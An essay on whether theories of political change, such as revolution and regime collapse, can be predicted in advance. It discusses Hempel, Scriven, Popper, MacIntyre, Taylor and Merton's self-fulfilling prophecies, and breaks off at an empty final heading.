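# Can Theories of Political Change Predict It in Advance?

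## What does it mean to predict political change in advance?

Scholars of revolution and war use "political change" to mean events that alter who holds power in a society or the rules by which they hold it. These include revolution, civil war, regime change (the replacement of one system of government by another) and state breakdown, in which a government loses its ability to rule because it runs out of money, its elite splits or its subjects revolt. The term also covers slower shifts in the distribution of power, meaning the relative shares of military, economic and organisational resources that states or groups hold. Ordinary elections mostly fall outside the subject, since they usually come on a known date and pollsters can ask voters beforehand how they intend to vote. Nobody can predict a revolution by polling in that way, and philosophers and social scientists have disagreed for nearly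 two centuries over whether a theory could predict one.

Many theories of political change start from disequilibrium, a mismatch between the distribution of power and the institutions or privileges that rest on an older distribution. The British House of Commons before 1832 is an example. Manchester had grown into one of the largest towns in the country but had no member of its own, while Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, had two. Manufacturers and merchants had gained wealth and numbers, but the distribution of seats was still largely medieval. An observer in 1820 who noticed the gap could reasonably have expected some kind of change. Parliament closed part of the gap by statute, after riots in several cities, but the mismatch alone did not guarantee that outcome rather than a revolution or a long repression.

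Theorists also separate structural conditions from triggers. A structural condition is a slowly changing feature of a society, such as debt or wages, that makes crisis more or less likely. A trigger is the event that sets off a crisis once structural conditions allow it. The French crown's debts had mounted for decades before 1789, and its finance ministers knew it. On 11 July that year, Louis XVI dismissed one of those ministers, Jacques Necker. Crowds filled the streets of Paris, and on 14 July they took the Bastille. Nobody could have predicted the date of the dismissal from the debt alone. A theory that explains revolution by public debt could therefore be correct and still not predict when a revolution will start.

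### What counts as a prediction

A prediction in advance is a statement about a future event that someone derives from stated premises and records before the event. This definition excludes lucky guesses, which aren't derived from premises, and memoirs whose authors claim, without an earlier record, to have foreseen the event.

Explanation works back from a known event to the circumstances that account for it. Retrodiction lies between prediction and explanation. A scholar retrodicts by deriving from a theory past facts that they did not use to build it. For example, they might develop a theory of revolt from French and Russian history, deduce what they should find in the tax records of Ming China, and only then go to the archive. The philosopher of science Heather Douglas, in *Reintroducing Prediction to Explanation*, would count this as full prediction, because Douglas defines prediction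 by what the predictor knows, not by when the event took place. Douglas contrasts prediction with accommodation, in which the theorist already has the evidence when building the theory.

That definition is sensible but hard to apply to revolutions. Almost everyone who theorises about revolt knows how 1789 and 1917 turned out, and this knowledge can influence which variables they choose even if they never use either case as data. A prediction recorded and dated before the event can't have been shaped by knowing the outcome, which is the main reason to give prediction in advance more weight than retrodiction.

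Extrapolation is different again, because it needs no theory. In *Large predictions in history*, a post on his blog Understanding Society, Daniel Little separates predictions based on a model of the underlying process from predictions based on a trend. A biologist who projects the spread of a disease through an isolated bird population has a model. Someone who expects water shortages in dry southern Utah within a few decades, because population density is rising there, has a trend and an argument about where it leads. A story by Bertrand Russell, retold in the thesis chapter *REALLY?*, illustrates the danger of relying on a trend alone. A chick that is fed every day has excellent grounds to expect more feed, until the farmer kills it. Little's political example is Martin Jacques's book *When China Rules the World*, which begins from a Goldman Sachs projection that China's economy would be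 bigger than America's by 2027. In 2024, China's economy was still about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates.

Another kind of prediction is conditional, with the form "if these conditions hold, this will follow". The thesis chapter *HOW?* reports a distinction the sociologist Charles Tilly drew between two ways of studying large changes. A retroactive analysis starts from an outcome and looks for its causes. A prospective analysis starts from a situation and asks what it will lead to if certain further things happen, so its conclusion is a conditional prediction. Even an eclipse forecast is conditional, since it assumes that no stray body disturbs the Moon before the date, but astronomers can take that condition for granted. A political scientist who writes that a regime will fall if its army splits cannot take the split for granted, and has not forecast the regime's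 fall until somebody also forecasts the split.

Predictions can also be probabilistic. In Little's example, an engineer might give a steel cable rated for 90,000 pounds a 40% chance of breaking under a load of 120,000. By contrast, a car in a press that exerts five million pounds will certainly be crushed. Claims about politics are nearly always probabilistic, like the one about the cable. This makes them more believable but also harder to disprove, since neither a broken cable nor an intact one shows that 40% was wrong.

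### Whether, where, when and how

The question "Will there be a revolution?" combines several questions: whether a crisis will come at all, where, when, and how it will unfold (who rises, who wins, and what replaces the old order). A theory may answer one of these and leave the others open. Seismologists, for example, know which faults will slip but not in which year.

The sociologist Charles Kurzman gives a political example in Good Authority's *Failing to forecast the Israeli-Palestinian crisis* (2014). Hamas and Israel went to war in July 2014, within days of the discovery of three murdered Israeli teenagers and then of a murdered Palestinian one. Renewed fighting seemed almost inevitable to Kurzman, given the two sides' long-declared aims, but he doubts that anyone could have predicted the timing, which depended on the murders and the revenge. Forecasters and sceptics can easily talk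 past each other about such a case, because forecasters focus on whether fighting would break out and sceptics on when. Predicting whether something will happen is also very easy if the time limit is loose enough. Almost every regime falls eventually, so a prediction that one will fall has little content unless it specifies a period.

"Known in advance" also has two meanings. It can mean that the prediction was on record before the event, which matters for judging the theory. It can also mean that the people whom the prediction concerns may have read it. A government that reads a forecast of revolt can raise wages or arrest the organisers, whereas publishing a comet's orbit does not change its course. A prediction whose publication changes the chance that it comes true is called a reflexive prediction. According to Douglas, the philosopher Ernest Nagel thought in 1961 that this was the only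 problem of prediction special to the social sciences. Publication gives the best proof that a forecast existed, but it also gives the people concerned a chance to make it fail. A sealed forecast avoids this problem, but nobody can use it until it is opened.

### If we can explain a revolution, could we have predicted it?

Historians have explained the French and Russian revolutions at great length. One might conclude that anyone who understands a past revolution that well should be able to predict the next one. The philosopher Carl Hempel developed this idea into a thesis about the logic of science.

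In his 1942 essay on general laws in history, which Little discusses in *Hempel after 70 years* (Understanding Society, 2012), Hempel held that historians explain events the same way physicists do, or would if their explanations were complete. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) gives the general form of such an explanation. Statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ, together explain an event if they are true and a statement E describing the event follows logically from them.

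Hempel and Oppenheim's first example is a thermometer dipped in hot water. The mercury drops for a moment and then climbs. The conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and is now in hot water. The laws concern how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. Someone who knew the conditions and the laws could have predicted this without ever having seen it happen. Hempel and Oppenheim concluded that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened when we produce the argument. In their view, an explanation is incomplete if its premises, had they been available in time, could not have been used to predict the event. "The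 car overturned because a tyre blew out" is incomplete by this standard, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the blowout alone.

Hempel thought historians rely on unstated regularities, such as one linking growing discontent to the outbreak of revolution. To turn that regularity into a law, one would have to say how much discontent, of what kind and in what surroundings, leads to revolution, and Hempel admitted that nobody could. He called explanations that rely on such regularities "explanation sketches". If he was right, a theory of political change that cannot predict revolutions has not fully explained past ones either.

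Michael Scriven, another philosopher of science, replied from 1959 onwards that some sciences can explain events they could not have predicted. His main case was evolutionary biology, where biologists can explain why a species survived even though they could not have foreseen it. In a famous medical example, paresis, a form of paralysis with dementia, occurs only in people who have had syphilis, but few people with syphilis develop it. A doctor told that a patient has syphilis should therefore predict no paresis, but if paresis appears, the syphilis explains it. Hempel objected that if a necessary condition were enough to explain an event, buying a ticket would explain winning the lottery. The same objection applies to structural conditions in politics. Heavy debt has preceded some famous revolutions, but many indebted states never have one, so debt alone explains little about why a revolution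 occurred.

Another of Scriven's examples is closer to politics. A man kills his unfaithful wife, and we explain the killing by his jealousy. The neighbours may have known that he was jealous, but only the killing showed them that he was jealous enough to kill. Explanations of revolutions often have the same structure. A historian writes that by early 1979 the Shah of Iran's soldiers had lost the will to defend the regime, and the best evidence for this is that the army stood aside in February. The explanation may well be true, but nobody could have used it with confidence in January. Hempel replied that his thesis concerned what one could have predicted if one had known the premises, and that our ignorance of them may be practical and temporary. Someone might one day find an independent test of how jealous a man is, for example. This reply saves the logic of his thesis, but forecasters of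 revolutions still face the problem of whether anyone can measure the soldiers' will, or a population's private opinions, before the day they matter.

By the late 1960s, according to Douglas, most philosophers had given up the claim that explanation and prediction mirror each other, partly because something can predict an event without explaining it. A falling barometer is a good ground for predicting rain but does not explain it. A statistical model could likewise forecast civil war well without any account of why wars start. Douglas still argues that a scientific explanation should be judged by whether it helps us generate new predictions that we can test, but does not want to revive the old thesis. *Prediction & explanation in historical natural science* supports Scriven's side. In it, Cleland finds that researchers often accept hypotheses about particular past events without any successful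 prediction, and that the predictions they do make are typically too vague to settle much. Geologists, for example, accept that an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago, even though they cannot predict when the next one will strike.

Little goes further and denies that the laws Hempel needed exist. People act from loyalty, faith and imitation as well as self-interest, and no generalisation about them holds for everyone all the time. Generalisations about whole societies, such as "revolutions don't happen when the general population is satisfied", also have exceptions and, in Little's view, do not permit prediction. Little prefers the approach of Doug McAdam, Sidney Tarrow and Charles Tilly, who looked for mechanisms that recur across strikes, revolutions and ethnic conflicts but combine differently each time. This seems right as an argument against deducing revolutions the way one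 deduces the movement of mercury. It is weaker against probabilistic forecasts, because a tendency with many exceptions can still shift the odds. *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (Hempel, 1962) had made room for such forecasts by distinguishing an inductive mode of explanation and prediction from the deductive one.

### The dispute in outline

The hope of predicting social development is as old as sociology. In the 1830s, the French philosopher Auguste Comte, in *On the Positivistic Approach to Society*, called scientific "prevision" the test of true science. He thought social phenomena could be predicted like any others, though less exactly because they are more complex. He saw that this required a strong assumption, that determinate laws limit what political action can achieve over the long run, because if legislators could divert events at will, no one could foresee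 them.

Karl Marx predicted that capitalism's crises would deepen and that the industrial working class would overthrow it. Karl Popper later attacked the idea of such prophecy. According to *REALLY?*, Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who judged research programmes by the new facts they predict, complained that Marxism had never successfully predicted a "stunning novel fact" and that Marxists kept amending the theory after the event. In 1989, communist governments across Eastern Europe fell within months, surprising nearly everyone, including most of those who studied them professionally.

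Some scholars concluded that social science should stop trying to predict. Fred Halliday, a specialist in the politics of the Middle East, argued in 2005 that its task is to explain the past and so bring out the main tendencies of the present. *REALLY?* replies that if we can discover a relationship between the past and the present, there must also be one between the present and the future. That is true, but it may not help much, because a connection that is clear afterwards can be impossible to see beforehand, as Scriven's example of the jealous husband shows.

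Others built forecasting systems. The Political Instability Task Force, a CIA project, aimed to develop statistical models of countries' prospects for major political change. Kurzman and Aseem Hasnain tested related models on Israeli-Palestinian interactions from 1979 to 2009, using news reports that a computer had sorted by type of event. Kurzman reports in Good Authority that the models predicted routine events fairly accurately but did far worse on wars, uprisings and peace accords. Their errors jumped, for instance, at the start of the First Intifada in 1987 and again at the Oslo Accord of 1993. The researchers tested the models on the same data they had used to fit them, so real forecasts, made without those data, would probably have been even less accurate. However, the study covers only one conflict and one family of models, and it tests day-to-day forecasts, which are about the most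 demanding way to predict when change will happen.

Anyone who holds that theories can predict political change therefore has to produce predictions dated before the events and say which of the questions those predictions answer. They also have to show that the theory predicted better than a simple benchmark forecast, such as "no change".

Sceptics have to prove something different, because a long record of failed predictions does not show that prediction is impossible. Little's Understanding Society gives four reasons for doubt: causes interact in ways that are too complex to calculate, outcomes depend on the exact conditions in which a process began, accidents such as the cold winter of 1812 can change the course of a military campaign, and people act to prevent what they see coming. These are all strong reasons to doubt that anyone can predict the year of a revolution. To rule out prediction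 altogether, a sceptic must show that they also rule out much more modest predictions, such as that civil war is ten times as likely in one country as in another over the next two years.

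## Does the growth of knowledge make history unpredictable?

In 1957, the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have proved by logic alone that nobody can predict the course of history. If the proof works, sceptics can reject such predictions without citing failed forecasts. Popper was arguing against historicism, his name for the view that social science should forecast the course of history by finding its laws or trends. He counted Plato, Comte, Hegel and Marx among its supporters. He had already attacked historicism in articles of 1944 and 1945, but later decided they had shown only that it was a fruitless method. He gave the refutation in the preface to the book version, *The Poverty of Historicism*, which Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes.

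The philosopher Herbert Marcuse reviewed Popper's book in *Historical Laws* (1959) and complained that he often couldn't tell who had ever held the theory Popper was attacking. Before Popper, "historicism" had usually meant a belief that each culture and period is unique, with little interest in laws or forecasts. Marcuse's complaint may be fair, but it doesn't affect the logic of Popper's argument, which would apply to anyone who claims to predict the course of history.

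### Popper's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method lets us predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So nobody can build a theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, from which to predict historical development.
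5. Historicists therefore have a mistaken aim, and historicism collapses.

Popper regarded the claim about future scientific knowledge as the decisive one. His informal reason is that nobody can know today what people will first find out tomorrow. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre retells an example that Popper suggested. A person in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The predictor describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that the prediction can no longer come true, because describing the wheel meant inventing it.

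Popper admitted that this reasoning was not a proof, but said he had one, which he eventually published in *The Open Universe* (1982). Its conclusion is that no "scientific predictor", whether a person or a calculating machine, can scientifically predict its own future results. Suppose a computer will finish a long calculation at noon tomorrow. To predict the answer, it would have to get it sooner, but if it gets the answer tonight, the answer is one of tonight's results. Popper extended this to whole societies. If a chemist in Leeds works out what a chemist in Osaka will find next year, the society they both belong to has the finding this year.

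McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, traces the premise about knowledge to a different source, Popper's belief that history does not always follow laws. Popper contrasted regular clocks with unpredictable clouds, and thought the world was more like a cloud than Newton's followers had supposed. But the premise doesn't depend on this view, because even if the computer were as regular as a clock, it still wouldn't have tomorrow's answer before working it out.

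### Does the conclusion follow?

David Gordon, in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, objects that Popper's premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and don't know now, then we have none of it now. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who warns students that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. That truism doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions, and Popper's logic likewise doesn't show that anyone will discover anything new. Gordon would bet that people will, as would almost everyone, so in practice the objection does little to weaken Popper's argument. But Popper's conclusion then depends on an expectation about the future as well as on logic.

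According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought it extremely likely that knowledge would go on shaping history, since all the evidence pointed to an ever closer link between the two. This is awkward for him because it is itself a forecast about the course of history, extrapolated from a trend. Philosophers had been attacking Popper's case against historicism for decades (for example, Peter Urbach in his 1978 article *Is Any of Popper's Arguments Against Historicism Valid?*) when Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defended the argument against some of its critics. But Lagerspetz also concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism.

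It is also possible to predict something about a discovery without knowing its content. Astronomers surveying the sky can predict that they will find thousands of new asteroids next year without knowing where any of them are. Gordon mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television with no idea how to build a set. Even a computer can predict some things about its own results. A chess program cannot determine its next move before choosing one, but it can predict that it will choose within thirty seconds.

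MacIntyre answers such cases by saying that anyone who knows what birds and machines are can form the idea of a flying machine. He restricts the argument to discoveries that require a radically new concept. Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, also holds that much future knowledge is inscrutable to us now. Newton could not have understood quantum physics, let alone predicted it, because he lacked the concepts, and for the same reason we cannot list even the questions that later scientists will ask. This seems right, but it makes the argument much narrower, because it now covers only the parts of history that depend on radically new ideas.

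The inference from "strongly influenced by knowledge" to "unpredictable" is even weaker, because discoveries don't affect every feature of a society equally. Everyone who will be forty in twenty years is already alive, so a government can estimate their number fairly well, barring a catastrophe, regardless of new discoveries in physics.

Popper conceded much of this in the same preface, where he wrote that his argument applies to historical developments only in so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. He also left social scientists free to test their theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. McDonough gives the example of a forecast that certain precisely described tax cuts will lead to growth of 2–3% over the next twelve months. This is a large concession for theories of political change, because new science can transform a society over a century but rarely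 determines whether a bankrupt government can pay its soldiers next winter. The argument therefore has much less force against short-range forecasts than against long-range ones.

Revolutions can also depend on nonscientific knowledge, such as a crowd's discovery that the soldiers won't shoot. Popper's first step covers this because it mentions human knowledge in general, but his second step is only about scientific knowledge. The crowd's discovery also requires no new concept. Anyone could have said the day before that the soldiers might refuse to fire, though it was hard to find out whether they would.

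The argument also does little to rule out probabilistic forecasts. Someone can give an experimental vaccine a 30% chance of working without knowing the result of the trial. In McDonough's summary, Popper's point is that unforeseen advances in knowledge might thwart any prediction about human development. That possibility is enough to defeat a claim that something must happen, but it doesn't defeat a claim that something will probably happen unless advances that would prevent it are likely. Only evidence can settle how likely they are. New knowledge can still make a probabilistic forecast unreliable by making past frequencies a bad guide. For instance, the rate of successful peasant revolts before gunpowder might be little help in predicting the rate after it.

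### Malthus and the food supply

McDonough illustrates Popper's reasoning with a forecast by the economist Thomas Malthus. In 1798, Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, whereas food production can at best grow by a fixed amount in the same time. He assumed Britain had 7 million people and just enough food for them. On his figures, a century of unchecked growth would produce 112 million people and food for only 35 million. But he expected hunger, disease, vice and postponed marriage to keep the population down to what the land could feed, so that most people would always live close to subsistence.

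World population has grown roughly eightfold since 1798, and people on average eat better than they did then. Malthus could not have known what later generations would learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births. In 1909, for example, the chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia, the basis of modern fertiliser, using nitrogen from the air, and four years later a German factory was producing it on a large scale.

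This fits Popper's account well, but the history of fertiliser also includes a successful forecast of a discovery. In 1898, the chemist William Crookes warned that wheat growers would run short of nitrogen within a few decades and argued that chemists would have to learn to take it from the air. He expected them to use electricity, whereas Haber's process relied on high pressure and a catalyst. But Crookes knew what the invention would have to do and why people would look for it. Malthus, by contrast, had reasoned as if no discovery large enough to matter would come. This assumption ruined his forecast, and a forecaster can avoid it without being able to describe any future invention.

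Malthus's theory also survives as a conditional prediction that most people will stay poor if farming methods improve only slowly and families stay large. Many economic historians think this describes the centuries before 1800 fairly well. The theory failed when those conditions no longer held, and Malthus could not have used it to predict when that would happen.

### Are trends laws?

Popper had another argument, which would apply even if knowledge stopped growing. He accused historicists of confusing trends with laws. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a statement of a trend describes one particular run of events, such as the rise in world population during the twentieth century. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so nobody can base a sound prediction on the trend alone. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, explains that we can never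 be sure we have considered all the conditions on which a trend depends, and so cannot say how long it will last. The further ahead a forecaster extrapolates, the more likely one of those conditions is to change.

Popper thought that human history was a single process, and that nobody can establish a law by observing a single process. The website Farnam Street quotes his comparison with a caterpillar, in which someone who has watched only one caterpillar grow, however carefully, cannot know that it will become a butterfly.

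The caterpillar comparison works for humanity as a whole, but less well for states. Someone who has watched a thousand caterpillars can predict what the next one will do, and scholars can compare hundreds of governments, revolts and civil wars. These cases differ far more than caterpillars do, and they are not independent, since revolutionaries copy one another. Still, only research can show whether they are alike enough to support predictions.

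It is also doubtful that Marx confused trends with laws, as Popper claimed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hudelson argued in 1980 that Marx had not done so, and that Popper had failed to show that there can be no laws of social development. Marx argued that employers profit by getting as much work as possible for as little pay as possible, and that this would eventually drive workers to revolt. He may have been wrong, but he did not simply extrapolate from a rising number of strikes. He tried to explain what produces the trend, as Popper thought one must.

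Daniel Little takes a position between Popper's and Marx's, looking for recurring mechanisms instead of laws. In *On the scope and limits of generalizations in the social sciences* (1993), he calls social patterns phenomenal regularities, as opposed to governing ones, because they result from these mechanisms and don't cause events themselves. If he is right, a pattern can support a forecast for as long as the mechanisms keep working the same way. A forecaster who understands the mechanisms also has some idea of what would stop them, unlike one who only extends a line on a graph.

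Finally, Popper argued that astronomers' success in predicting eclipses is no reason to expect that revolutions can be predicted. Astronomers can assume that the conditions their forecasts depend on will hold, but he thought this was possible over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar system nearly is. Human society keeps changing and does not repeat itself, and he considered every historical event unique.

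No two eclipses are exactly alike, yet astronomers predict them, so unique historical events could also be predictable if they resemble each other in the respects that the prediction concerns. A more serious objection is that political systems are not isolated from other influences. A theory of revolution that covers a country's debts and elites but leaves out foreign armies, harvests and epidemics will sometimes fail, even if it is right about the factors it covers.

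### MacIntyre's four sources of unpredictability

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre began by observing that social scientists had found no laws. The best they had produced were generalisations such as James Davies's 1962 thesis that revolutions occur when a period of rising and partly satisfied expectations is followed by a setback. Another is Rosalind and Ivo Feierabend's 1966 thesis that the most and least modernised societies are the most stable, and those midway the most prone to violence. The historian Walter Laqueur cited Russia in 1917 and China in 1949 as exceptions to Davies's thesis, and Latin America as an exception to the Feierabends'. Physicists would abandon a law with such exceptions or specify where it does not hold. Social scientists did neither, and MacIntyre thought they were right, because human life constantly produces exceptions, which he traced to four sources.

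Radically new ideas outside science are also impossible to predict. Nobody could have predicted Luther's doctrine that faith alone saves before someone had formulated it, and the doctrine helped to divide Europe politically for more than a century. MacIntyre adds an argument from mathematical logic. Alonzo Church had shown that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every formula of arithmetic, whether it has a proof. MacIntyre infers that no computer program could pick out even some of the formulas that mathematicians will prove in the next ten years. This inference goes too far, because Church's result rules out only a procedure that works for every formula. A program could still pick some of them correctly or give the odds that a formula will be proved.

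People cannot predict a choice they have not yet made. An observer might predict it for them, but the observer also has undecided choices, which may affect what the other person does. MacIntyre tests this with the example of a chess player who knows that he and his identical twin always make the same moves in the endgame. If he is told that his brother faced the same position yesterday, he can predict that he will make his brother's move, but not whether he will move the knight or the bishop.

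This argument applies only to the extent that observers influence what they are trying to predict. It may explain why a president's closest adviser can't predict what the president will do. It doesn't apply to a historian abroad whom the president has never heard of, though that historian faces other difficulties.

Social life is like a game in which rivals try to guess each other's moves, and each other's guesses, while trying to mislead each other. They also play several games at once. In MacIntyre's example, union leaders bargain over wages while hoping for jobs with the employers or the government after they retire, the employers want a government contract, and one of the officials at the table is thinking of running for office in a district where the labour vote is crucial.

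Often nobody knows which game they are playing. MacIntyre describes a board game of the Battle of Gettysburg that a moderately good player can win for the Confederates, although Robert E. Lee, a far better general, lost the battle. The player knows which units will take part, where, and for how long, whereas Lee did not even know that a battle at Gettysburg was about to begin. MacIntyre thinks that Jeffrey Milstein and William Mitchell made a related mistake in their 1968 simulation of the Vietnam War. They relied on official American figures, some of which the military had falsified, and the Tet Offensive upset their predictions. They then proposed to include the factors behind Tet in future studies, as if one could list every relevant factor in advance.

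This problem is worst in wars, coups and negotiations, where people have the most to gain from secrecy. It is milder for slow changes such as the ageing of a population, which nobody can hide for long.

Pure accidents can affect political events, and no plan or theory can allow for all of them. William III of England died after his horse stumbled on a molehill. Napoleon had a cold at Waterloo and delegated command to Marshal Ney, who sent in the Imperial Guard two hours too late. How much such accidents matter depends on the question being asked. Ney's delay may have decided the battle, but Austrian and Russian armies were already marching on France, so a victory at Waterloo might only have postponed Napoleon's defeat.

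Kenneth McIntyre, in *Practical Reason and Teleology*, connects all four sources of unpredictability with the fact that people act on their own judgement, good or bad. This connection holds for new ideas, undecided choices and bargaining, but not for accidents like the mole.

This unpredictability is compatible with determinism and does not require free will in any strong sense. MacIntyre imagines computers that make decisions, exchange information and compete with each other. An engineer could explain every electrical event inside them, yet the computers could not foresee their own radically new ideas or the choices they had not yet made. They would also try to outguess one another, and a power failure could stop them. The philosopher Roberts similarly points out that physical laws might determine every human action even if the social sciences have no laws.

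MacIntyre concedes that much of life is predictable. People keep to schedules and know what to expect of each other. The economist Thomas Schelling asked a hundred people where and when they would go to meet a stranger in Manhattan if the two could not communicate. By MacIntyre's account, more than eighty chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. Statistical regularities may hold even when nobody knows the cause. For example, the best guide to how a man in Britain will vote is how his best friend votes. Natural causes such as plague and malnutrition limit what people can do. There are also causal regularities in society, such as the way class largely determined a person's chances of education in nineteenth- and twentieth-century Britain and Germany.

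MacIntyre says that good social generalisations should begin with a phrase like "characteristically and for the most part", because we can never say precisely where they stop holding. He denies that this merely makes them probabilistic, since physicists know which systems their probabilistic laws apply to. This is a serious warning about base rates, because someone may know how often governments fell between 1950 and 1990 without knowing whether that rate applies today. Such rates can still be useful, though, since a forecaster can apply them to later years and count the errors.

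MacIntyre must also explain how, if nobody can predict radically new ideas, he can know that no genius will ever find a way to make human affairs predictable. He admits that he has no proof and says only that he can make no sense of the suggestion that someone might. So unlike Popper, he does not claim logical certainty for his conclusion as a whole.

### Taylor on the lack of words

In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), another philosopher, Charles Taylor, gave three reasons why exact prediction of human affairs is impossible. One is that nobody can seal off politics or the economy from outside interference, a problem Taylor says meteorologists share. Another is that the study of people depends on interpretation, which cannot be as exact as measurement, and small differences in interpretation can lead to very different forecasts.

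Taylor's deepest reason is that people are partly what they take themselves to be. When their understanding of themselves changes, they change, and observers need new terms to describe them. Astronomers can describe every past and future state of the solar system in the same terms, but a medieval Catholic could have described the Puritans only as heretics. Later scholars could describe Catholicism and Puritanism as two attitudes to the sacred, but they acquired that general concept partly by studying the Reformation and its aftermath.

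Taylor's argument makes a strong case against predicting what will replace an old order, but a much weaker one against predicting that the order will break down. He allows that people often sense a big change coming but lack the words to say what it will be. An observer in 1500 could not have described Calvin's Geneva, but could have expected more revolts against the Church, since the Hussites had fought a long one in Bohemia some eighty years earlier.

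Taylor concluded that we cannot judge the sciences of man by their ability to predict. But in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, Rosenberg (1993) insists that anything added to scientific knowledge must withstand tests of predictive success. If both are right, social science adds nothing to scientific knowledge. However, Taylor's argument is against exact prediction, and a theory can pass a predictive test without being exact, as those used in weather forecasting regularly do.

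### Which predictions do these arguments rule out?

These arguments are most damaging to the claim that a society must pass through a known series of stages. McDonough takes Marx as the clearest case. Marx held that feudalism had to give way to capitalism and capitalism to socialism, with the revolution coming first in the most advanced capitalist countries. He could not have been certain of this, because he could not have known that no later discovery, idea or institution would interfere. Some capitalists, for example, may have learned from Marx how to avoid a revolution. Gordon replies that we may know some things about the future without knowing everything, and that the end of capitalism may be one of them. That is logically possible, but a Marxist would need a reason to think that no discovery could rescue capitalism.

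McDonough argues that Popper's refutation does not apply to Oswald Spengler, who wrote *The Decline of the West*, because Spengler relied on intuition and Popper's premise covers only rational and scientific methods. But a forecast made by intuition would not support any theory, even if it came true.

A political scientist might claim that a government that cannot pay its army is five times as likely to fall within three years as one that can. This claim is conditional and probabilistic, covers a short period, and uses only concepts we already have. Popper explicitly allowed predictions about what happens under stated conditions, and the claim is compatible with everything MacIntyre and Taylor say. Lohse (2024) examined three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle, and rejected all three because they do not fit what social scientists do and have achieved.

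The figure of five might be wrong, or right for one century and wrong for the next. MacIntyre complained that most sociologists and political scientists kept no systematic record of their predictions, and he suggested that they study their errors. He guessed that the errors would not be randomly distributed, so studying them might show in which areas of life chance plays the largest part.

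## Does publishing a prediction change the outcome?

Popper's argument was about discoveries that nobody has made yet, but a published forecast is also new knowledge, and the people it concerns can act on it. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton imagined a solvent bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent. Depositors who believe the rumour line up to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others, and within days the bank is insolvent. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as an initially false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true.

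In Merton's political example, two governments become convinced that war between them is inevitable. Each arms to defend itself and takes the other's arming as preparation for attack, until the expectation of war helps bring it about. Whoever predicted the war will then cite it as proof that they were right. An accountant could show from the bank's books that the rumour was false when it started, but no similar inspection could show whether the two governments would otherwise have stayed at peace.

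Publishing a prediction can also make it false. Merton called such a prediction a "suicidal prophecy" and discussed it only in a footnote. Suppose a newspaper reports in February that a group of colonels will seize power in March. The president reads the report and arrests them, so there is no coup. The forecast has failed, even though the reporters were right about the plot.

### Did Marx's readers prevent the revolution?

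McDonough thinks Marx defeated his own forecast, because capitalists could read him, learn which grievances were dangerous and address them. McDonough calls Marx's writings a handbook for preventing the revolution, but doesn't name any capitalist who used them that way. To support this account, a historian would have to find employers or ministers who made concessions because of the forecast, and some reason to think workers would otherwise have revolted.

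Germany looks like a promising place to search for an example. Lidtke's *German Social Democracy and German State Socialism, 1876-1884* describes how Chancellor Otto von Bismarck tried to destroy the Social Democratic Party with a law of October 1878, and how the authorities suppressed its organisation and newspapers. The movement kept growing, as the election of 1881 showed. That November, the Kaiser announced a programme of social legislation. *Die kaiserliche Botschaft Kaiser Wilhelms I. zur Sozialpolitik*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes the programme as a carrot to go with the whip. In an 1884 speech on workers' compensation, published in Macmillan's *Speech Before the Reichstag*, Bismarck said the state had a duty to prevent justified complaints that the Social Democrats could exploit.

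This is good evidence that Bismarck's motive was partly to weaken the socialists. But he was responding to a party that was winning votes, and he would have had the same reason to act if Marx had never predicted anything. If Marx's forecast had an effect, it probably worked indirectly, by encouraging the people who built the party.

Outside the socialist movement, Marx may not have had many readers at the time. Magness and Makovi (2023), in *The Mainstreaming of Marx*, counted mentions of several authors in eleven English-language journals before 1917. They found 198 for Marx, 407 for the sociologist Herbert Spencer and 805 for Adam Smith. They argue that the Russian Revolution made Marx famous, because after 1917 he was cited far more often than a weighted mix of other writers whose citations had previously matched his. Durlauf, Gauthier and Parent (2025), in *Marx's Fame*, reply that the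 data fit equally well with the view that the substance of his ideas made him famous. That dispute is about why his fame grew, so it doesn't affect the low count before 1917. Still, a factory owner could have heard of Marx's forecast from a strike leader without reading an economics journal, and Magness and Makovi accept that Marx already had influence in radical movements.

The evidence is better for the years after 1917. In *Reforming to Survive*, Rasmussen and Knutsen used Norwegian archives to trace how the elite's fear of revolution changed and what concessions the elite made. They also compared countries, judging how credible the threat of revolution was in each partly by who attended the 1919 meeting of the Comintern, the international organisation of communist parties. States that faced a greater threat expanded their social policies more, and some of the differences lasted for decades.

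So fear of revolution probably did produce reforms. But an actual revolution in Russia had frightened these elites, not a forecast from the previous century. The comparison also doesn't show that the reforms prevented revolutions. Showing that would require checking whether revolutions were more common in countries that faced a similar threat and conceded nothing. Even if McDonough is right, Marx's forecast was still wrong, because he claimed much more than the conditional prediction that workers will revolt unless employers make concessions.

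### Can a forecaster allow for the reaction?

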